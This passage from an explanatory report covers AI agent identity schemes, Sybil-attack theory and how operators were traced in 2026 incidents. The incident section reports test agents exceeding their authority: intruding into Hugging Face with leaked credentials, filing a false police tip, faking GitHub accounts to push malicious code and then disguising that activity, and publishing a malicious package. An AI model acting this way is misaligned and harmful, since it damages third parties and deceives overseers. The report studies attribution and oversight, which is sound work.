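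If names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain because the other players can punish a cheat in the next round. If names are free, a cheat can take the extra point and come back as a newcomer. Players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly enough that starting again costs at least as much as cheating gains. But when an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 and the established player gets 2 instead of 1, so the pair loses a point overall. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about

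1 − α / (2 − α)

If 10% of players leave after each round, the loss is about 5%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable pattern of behaviour does noticeably better. Established players must do sufficiently better than newcomers, or players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to take from newcomers, because they gain part of what the newcomers lose. The proof assumes that fewer than 30% of players leave each round, that the group is large and that players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, everyone could cooperate under the threat that a single act of cheating would end all cooperation. This arrangement fails when players make mistakes, because one accidental act of cheating would end cooperation for everyone.

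The same reasoning applies to a shop, which has to be wary of every new customer if it can't recognise returning cheats. Anthropic's tighter rules for new API accounts are an example of this caution. The 5% figure doesn't apply to shoe sales, however, because a shop and its customers do not play exactly the same game.

Charging for each name is an alternative, but it works poorly when some people are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average and a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. The fee would have to exceed 100 to stop the wealthy from cheating, while a poor player would earn only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation.

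Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considered whether computers on a network could detect duplicate identities without a central issuer. In his model, a computer knows the others only through their messages. Two participants can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

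- A participant with 100 times the resources of the weakest legitimate one can present at least 100 identities.
- If the tests happen at different times, one participant can present any number of identities by reusing the same resources.
- If a new identity needs 50 existing ones to vouch for it, a group of 50 dishonest participants can create as many as it likes.
- If 1,000 honest participants do not coordinate their tests and 50 vouchers are enough, even the weakest participant can obtain 20 identities.

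Douceur concludes that, under realistic conditions, a large system needs a central authority to stop people from creating false identities. The authority may be implicit, as when a system counts IP addresses or hardware keys and so relies on whoever issues them. But Douceur does not explain how an authority would ensure that each person gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this requires a manual or in-person check in practice, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

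### The main designs

Chan and colleagues propose that the company running an AI system give each session an ID that combines a code for the system with a code for the session. If one session starts others, their IDs link back to it. In one scenario, an agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. A reloaded session keeps its ID, and a branch gets a new ID linked to the old one. The links can be incomplete because a user may recreate a session by hand without the company noticing.

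Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent registers with a third party under the name of a responsible person or company and receives a pairwise pseudonym, which normally means that each service sees a different one. The registry can also hold a profile of the agent that lists its models, what it may do and who authorised it. A service can ignore all of this, check only that the pseudonym exists, or ask for parts of the profile.

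Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, present a system called BAID that ties an agent to both its operator and its code. The agent's identifier combines a hash of the program, a hash of its configuration and the user's ID. The user registers it on a blockchain after an identity check that keeps their real name off the ledger. The agent then gives each service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. The proof covers three things:

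1. The operator's face matches a stored template.
2. The agent's configuration matches the registered one.
3. The registered program carried out each step, in order, using genuine replies from outside services such as the model provider.

On an Apple M1 computer, the proofs for a three-turn session took about 2.7 minutes to produce, but a service could check the final one in 93 milliseconds. The evaluation measured only resource use and speed, so it doesn't show how well the system would resist someone trying to escape or forge an identity.

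Hood (2026) proposes in *AGTP Identifier Chain* that every request carry two permanent identifiers. The Agent-ID is a hash of the agent's registration document, and the Owner-ID leads to the legal identity of the person or organisation responsible. Each record of an action contains a hash of the previous record, so investigators can tell if someone has removed or altered a record.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a narrower scheme. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) describes how an agent signs its web requests with a private key. A header directs the website to the matching public key, which is listed in a directory at a standard address. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the private key for a public key in that directory. If the directory belongs to a company with a million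 users, the signature identifies the company but not the user.

*HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) also allows a signer to send a public key without connecting it to a name. A website could recognise the key on the next visit, but the signer could replace it at any time. An IETF proposal from May, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a card that states the signer's identity and purpose.

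| Design | What survives a change of key | Who can trace it to a person | What happens to an unregistered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session IDs (Chan and colleagues) | The ID, until the user starts a new session | The company running the system, if it records which user had which session | It keeps its access, but services may limit what it can do |
| Pairwise pseudonyms (Hadfield and colleagues) | The registry's record of who is responsible | The registry, or a neutral party that holds the data | Each service decides |
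| BAID (Lin and colleagues) | The user's ID; the agent's ID changes with its code | Anyone can see which agents share a user ID, but naming the user requires records from the identity check | It cannot produce the proof, and each service decides what to do |
| AGTP (Hood) | Both the Agent-ID and the Owner-ID | The platform that registered the agent | Systems that follow the draft refuse its requests |
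| Signed web requests (IETF) | The directory's address, if the signer publishes the new key there | Whoever knows who runs the directory and, for a shared agent, which user sent the request | Each website decides |

### A banned operator returns

Suppose the operator of the shoe-buying agent registers under their real name, and the shop knows the agent by the pseudonym K7. The shop bans K7 for breaking the one-pair rule. The operator then registers another agent and tries again. Whether the ban stops the second agent depends on how the issuer assigns pseudonyms.

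| | A new pseudonym for each agent | One pseudonym per person at each shop | One blind-signed pseudonym per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop sees | A new customer | K7 again | K7 again, or an agent with no pseudonym |
| What the issuer knows | The operator's name and both pseudonyms | The operator's name and K7 | That the operator has a pseudonym, but not which one |
| What a court can get from the issuer | The name behind both pseudonyms | The name behind K7 | A list of people who have pseudonyms |

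If each agent gets its own pseudonym, registration does not enforce the ban. Hadfield and colleagues describe the pseudonym as assigned to an agent, so their design may not enforce the ban unless the registry also compares owners. Hood's draft explicitly lets owners register agents under separate Owner-IDs to keep their activities apart. This helps a person keep a medical appointment from being linked to their shopping, but it also helps the banned operator. BAID's identity check shows that a user is a real person, but it does not by itself show that they have registered only once.

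The shop could ask the registry whether the new pseudonym belongs to the owner of K7. If it does, the shop could refuse the order without learning the operator's name. Alternatively, the registry could calculate each pseudonym from the owner's record, the shop's name and a secret key. The operator would then always have the pseudonym K7 at the shoe shop.

The third column follows Friedman and Resnick's own solution, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier:

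1. The operator creates a new key and disguises it by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The operator sends the disguised key to the issuer, with a signature that proves their real identity.
3. The issuer checks that this person does not already have an identifier for this group of services, then signs the disguised key.
4. The operator removes the random number, which leaves the issuer's valid signature on the original key.

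The shop can verify the signature, but even the issuer can't tell which person holds the key. The issuer might still guess by comparing the time it signed a key to the time a new key first appeared, so Friedman and Resnick suggest that the holder wait a random time before using the key.

With a blind signature, the shop gets a lasting ban and the operator stays anonymous, because a ban only requires linking activity to the same operator. However, if the operator had paid with a stolen card, a court would need to attribute the payment to a person, and it could not get the name from the issuer.

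In each case, the limit works only if the operator can't get another identifier elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick point out that competing issuers would have to share information about who already has an identifier. One person can also own several companies. If the registry treats each company as a separate customer, the operator can return under a new one, so the registry would have to check who owns each company.

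Some governments are also considering legal recognition for companies that people own but only AI agents run. Hadfield and colleagues report that in August 2026 Argentina's Congress was considering a bill to recognise such companies, a month after Delaware introduced a similar proposal. They warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to avoid liability. An investigator might trace an agent to such a company and find that no person there decided what the agent did.

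### Borrowed names and copied agents

The operator could also use someone else's name. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, since the borrower could damage their reputation. Chan and colleagues make a similar point, but note that an ID's owner can use it honestly and pass on what they obtain with it, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. The existing trade in accounts suggests that at least some people would sell access to their names.

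Even an imperfect limit can make it more expensive for a banned operator to return. Suppose the operator makes $40 on each extra pair of shoes and the shop bans each name after one order. The operator would lose money buying names at $60 each but would still profit at $10 each. The limit may therefore stop a shoe reseller but not someone who expects to make thousands of dollars from each name.

A borrowed or stolen name also makes attribution less reliable. A court that asks for the person behind the pseudonym will get the name's owner, who may know the operator or may be a victim of identity theft. Chan and colleagues say that investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive or as their only evidence.

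Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure only one copy of an agent exists unless its identity depends on particular hardware. In BAID, two copies with the same code, configuration and user would have the same identifier. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system must keep track of agents that people copy, split or merge, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Copies matter less if the shop's rule applies to people. A thousand copies registered to one person still have one responsible owner, so the shop can limit that owner to one pair of shoes. An investigator who wants to know which copy placed an order needs more detail, such as Chan and colleagues' session IDs. A merged agent is harder to handle because it may have two owners, and the registry would need a rule for which one is responsible.

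### Agents that never register

A shop can refuse unregistered agents only if it can recognise them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, notes that some agents work through the customer's ordinary browser or app and may be indistinguishable from the customer. An operator the shop has banned could therefore leave its agent unregistered and let the shop assume that a person is ordering.

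The shop could close this gap by requiring people to register too. Friedman and Resnick's solution effectively does this, because players distrust anyone who doesn't use a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. But then every customer would have to prove their identity to some issuer to buy shoes, even if they have never used an agent.

Loosemore recommends checking the credentials of agents that declare themselves and limiting important actions, whoever appears to be taking them. The limits include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, and a receipt that lets the customer challenge or undo the action. The confirmation protects a customer whose agent has gone wrong, but it does little against a banned operator, who would approve the order.

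### Privacy and exclusion

Identification would be especially harmful to people who have good reasons to hide their names, such as whistleblowers or members of an online support group for people with AIDS. It also may not improve behaviour as much as its supporters expect. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a review of research on online speech, argues that identifying speakers can make misinformation worse when politics is polarised. That evidence concerns public debate, so it is little help in judging whether identification would deter someone from breaking a shop's rules.

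Pairwise pseudonyms make it harder for services to track people, but the registry still records who everyone is. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a database and that governments could force its owner to reveal users. Releasing names only through legal process, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, offers less protection where courts are weak or the law is oppressive. With blind signatures, the issuer has no list connecting names to pseudonyms, which avoids this risk but also means a court can't get a name from the issuer.

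A permanent identifier that every service can read creates a greater privacy risk. Hood acknowledges that someone with enough AGTP records could build a profile of an agent's activity, and suggests replacing individual owners' names with pseudonyms. But services can still combine their records if an owner's pseudonym is the same everywhere.

Friedman and Resnick leave open how many services one identifier should cover. As with chip IDs, wider coverage makes a ban more effective but lets services compare more of a customer's activity.

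Registration can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. People who run their own agents have no provider to issue an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like the one that gives websites their security certificates. This would help honest users, but it would not limit how many IDs each person could get. They also warn that services could use IDs to rank people and unfairly deny some of them access. They recommend keeping services open to agents without IDs and focusing any ID requirements on consequential actions, such as large payments.

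### Rules and drafts at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is or who operates it. In some countries, laws require identity checks for certain financial transactions. An agent that pays from a bank account may therefore have a verified person behind the account, though not necessarily the operator.

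In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that the US had no federal law on AI identity and that no country had a framework for deciding who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, as of August, US federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

US lawmakers have made at least two proposals. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty for agents to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which lawmakers introduced on 24 July, would require AI web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The bill is directly relevant to disputes like the one between Cloudflare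 and Perplexity, but a shopping agent might not count as a crawler.

A draft plan from Estonia's government comes closer to a limit per person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes an "agent code" in a shared register, which would let authorities check whom an agent is acting for. An earlier plan covered companies and allowed several agents per person. The October version starts with individuals, who could register one agent each. Experts told the government that the plan could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims. Individuals may register a code, so an operator who wanted to avoid recognition could presumably go without one.

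The technical proposals are also unfinished. Signed web requests became a working-group draft at the IETF on 1 September. AGTP is an individual author's draft and was due to expire on 3 December unless renewed. Hood says that keeping AGTP's records would satisfy the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules, but that is the author's own reading of the law. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identification as a recurring challenge at the IETF's San Francisco meeting and asks what it would mean for the people agents act for.

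Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, laws and guidelines and considered only one ready for use. That one gives running programs short-lived credentials. The credentials show that a trusted program is making a request, but not what the program will do next or which person is responsible.

Companies have started selling their own identity checks for agents. Vouched, for example, adapts the checks that banks make on customers. Otsuka and colleagues found that such products use incompatible credentials and rely on different issuers, so a shop that uses one company's product may not recognize an agent registered with another.

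## How agents were identified in incidents of 2026

No general registry of agents existed in 2026, so investigators had to identify agents from server logs, stolen credentials and the records that AI developers keep of their own tests. The agents in the incidents below were all carrying out tests or other internal tasks for their operators.

| Incident | When the agent acted | Who connected it to its operator | Main evidence | Time since the first known action |
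|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9–13 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matching records at the two companies | 11 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | Presumably its own record of the task | 81 days until the police knew |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25–28 July | The institute | A network alert, then the agent's log | 3 days |
| Three intrusions during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic | A search of 141,006 test runs | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
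| A fourth intrusion during Anthropic's tests | January | Anthropic | Logs that the first search had missed | At least 6 months |

### What Hugging Face knew

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. It describes the intruder as an autonomous agent that spread its actions across many short-lived machines, apparently using a harness built for security research.

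The company did not know which model the agent used. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran on two OpenAI models in an internal test. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used. Outsiders had no access to that model, so they could not have prepared a fingerprint for it. At best, an open-set test might have shown that the model was unfamiliar.

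Tracing the accounts would have led investigators to the wrong people. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that belonged to other users and were already exposed online. The agents also stored files in someone else's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and sent traffic through a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agent took over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs the agent had left on the Modal customer's machine, then compared them with its own platform logs. These records showed in detail what the agent had done, but on 16 July Hugging Face still could not say who was running it.

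### How the two companies connected their investigations

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. For the next three days, neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents in a cybersecurity test. The alert did not suggest a connection with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators examined files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials among them, which is how OpenAI knew to contact Hugging Face.

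Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

The three matches differ in strength. A credential is a long, random string, so two companies will not find the same one by coincidence, but it is uncertain who else had it. Some Hugging Face credentials were already public, and OpenAI does not say whether the two that matched were among them. According to OpenAI, the matching credentials meant only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

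The hostname points directly to OpenAI, but an intruder can put another company's hostname in a file. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or whether an outsider would have recognised it.

The Organization 1 account is better evidence because OpenAI knew that its agents had stored files there, and Hugging Face knew that its intruder had used the same account. The account's password or key had also leaked, so in principle a stranger could have used it too. But a single group of agents is a much more likely explanation for all three matches than a stranger who used the same account and the same credentials and also left OpenAI's hostname behind.

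Hugging Face therefore already had two of the three clues in its records, but it needed another company to recognise them. OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials in OpenAI's files came from a real intrusion. Comparing the records took less than a day once OpenAI knew which company to ask.

OpenAI's July announcement says that its security team discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report of this sequence, and OpenAI's later technical report confirms it.

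Identification was unusually easy in this case because OpenAI was not trying to hide. It investigated its own alert, preserved the files, called the victim and published the result. An operator who had ordered the intrusion would have had no reason to do any of this. The companies accused in the distillation campaigns did not come forward in this way. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and had OpenAI not come forward, the next step would probably have been to get records from Modal and Organization 1. Those would have identified the customers whose machine and account the agents had used, and perhaps provided some addresses to trace.

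### A tip that looked like spam

On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The form indicated that the sender might have information about a murder listed on the site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

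Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter marked the tip as spam before it reached detectives. The filter classified the tip correctly, but this only required determining whether the message was worth reading. People have little reason to find out who sent a message once it is in a spam folder.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October about the false homicide tip that Claude had entered on their website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers behaviour it had observed in its own tests and work. The police had only the submitted form, but Anthropic probably found the tip in its record of the task, which would have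 included the website's address and the text Claude entered.

Anthropic's report does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved. Leaving out the names is reasonable, but without them the owner of a website Anthropic had missed could not easily use the report to recognise a strange form in their own records.

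### Fake accounts on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake accounts to make the proposal look popular.

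People on GitHub could stop the attempt without identifying the agent, because they only had to judge the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that a user publicly identified the malicious code. The agent then tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and posted more fake endorsements, but a maintainer still refused the change.

AISI found the agent through its own network. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Tor can hide a visitor's address from GitHub, but AISI could still see that one of its own machines was using Tor. Staff began checking the agent's log within minutes and found the proposed code change. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

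The accounts alone could have misled an investigator at GitHub. Several belonged to one agent but looked like different people who agreed with each other. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them, so a single account could represent more than one agent. AISI logged each run separately. It reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them.

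AISI was running the agent, but recognising its model, Mythos 5, would have led an investigator to Anthropic. Two of the 19 actions came from an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so identifying the models would have led to two providers when there was only one operator.

### The operator's own records

An operator's log normally includes the address of every website or server the agent contacted, so an operator who finds a harmful action can usually tell whom it affected. The victim's log may contain only a stolen account and the address of a relay. If operators check their logs, it is therefore much easier to trace an incident from the operator to the victim than from the victim to the operator.

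OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the access.

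In one of these incidents, Claude also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. Anthropic later told PyPI about the incident and gave it information for recognising the activity. As with the spam filter in Philadelphia, the defence worked without anyone having to identify the operator.

According to SecurityWeek, the search missed a batch of logs that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent AI evaluator. Those logs recorded a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million logs, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no more cases. An operator can therefore have evidence of an intrusion for months without knowing it, even after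 searching for it.

On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion began, an alert led OpenAI staff to the test whose agents were behaving strangely. The staff on call identified the agents correctly but did not understand how serious the behaviour was, and decided that they did not need to stop the test.

Logs are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why. The Record notes that AISI saw Mythos 5's reasoning through summaries written by a smaller model. It adds that Anthropic's research has often found written reasoning to be inaccurate, although METR's work suggests that it can still be very informative. These limitations matter for judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone, but much less for establishing which agent created an account.

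Outsiders usually have to trust the operator's description of its logs. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September to complain that the company had not released the logs he had requested. Anthropic had said in July that it could not publish most of them without exposing the affected organisations. It planned to publish one redacted log and was discussing letting METR review all of them. OpenAI also brought in METR, along with the research group Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike.

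A victim's records can provide another check. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion has to fit the times, credentials and commands that Hugging Face recorded, so OpenAI could not easily misreport the main events without Hugging Face noticing. Hugging Face could not use those records to check which models were involved. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that the company had named two models from a larger combination. The later technical report says there were two in total. The difference may reflect a more complete investigation, but only OpenAI has the records to settle it.

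### When nobody comes forward

All of these operators were identified, partly because Anthropic and AISI disclosed incidents that their own staff had found. Without those disclosures, the police would have had only a spam message and GitHub only a rejected code change, and neither would necessarily have known that an agent was involved. Published incidents therefore make attribution look easier than it is.

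The Hugging Face intrusion was different because the victim announced it first. Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that agents had carried out a serious attack, but nobody could name their operator. The operator might have remained unknown if it had wanted to stay hidden.

One person in that case, who was not the agent's operator, is still unidentified in public accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account of the outside parties on 30 July, making clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had no part in OpenAI's deployment. An unknown third party had set up the software on the Modal machine and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another security test. The label did not show who had deployed the software, since anyone can give a program that name. Hugging Face could not identify the third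 party even with the agent's logs from the machine, but Modal may be able to, since it presumably has an account record for the customer.
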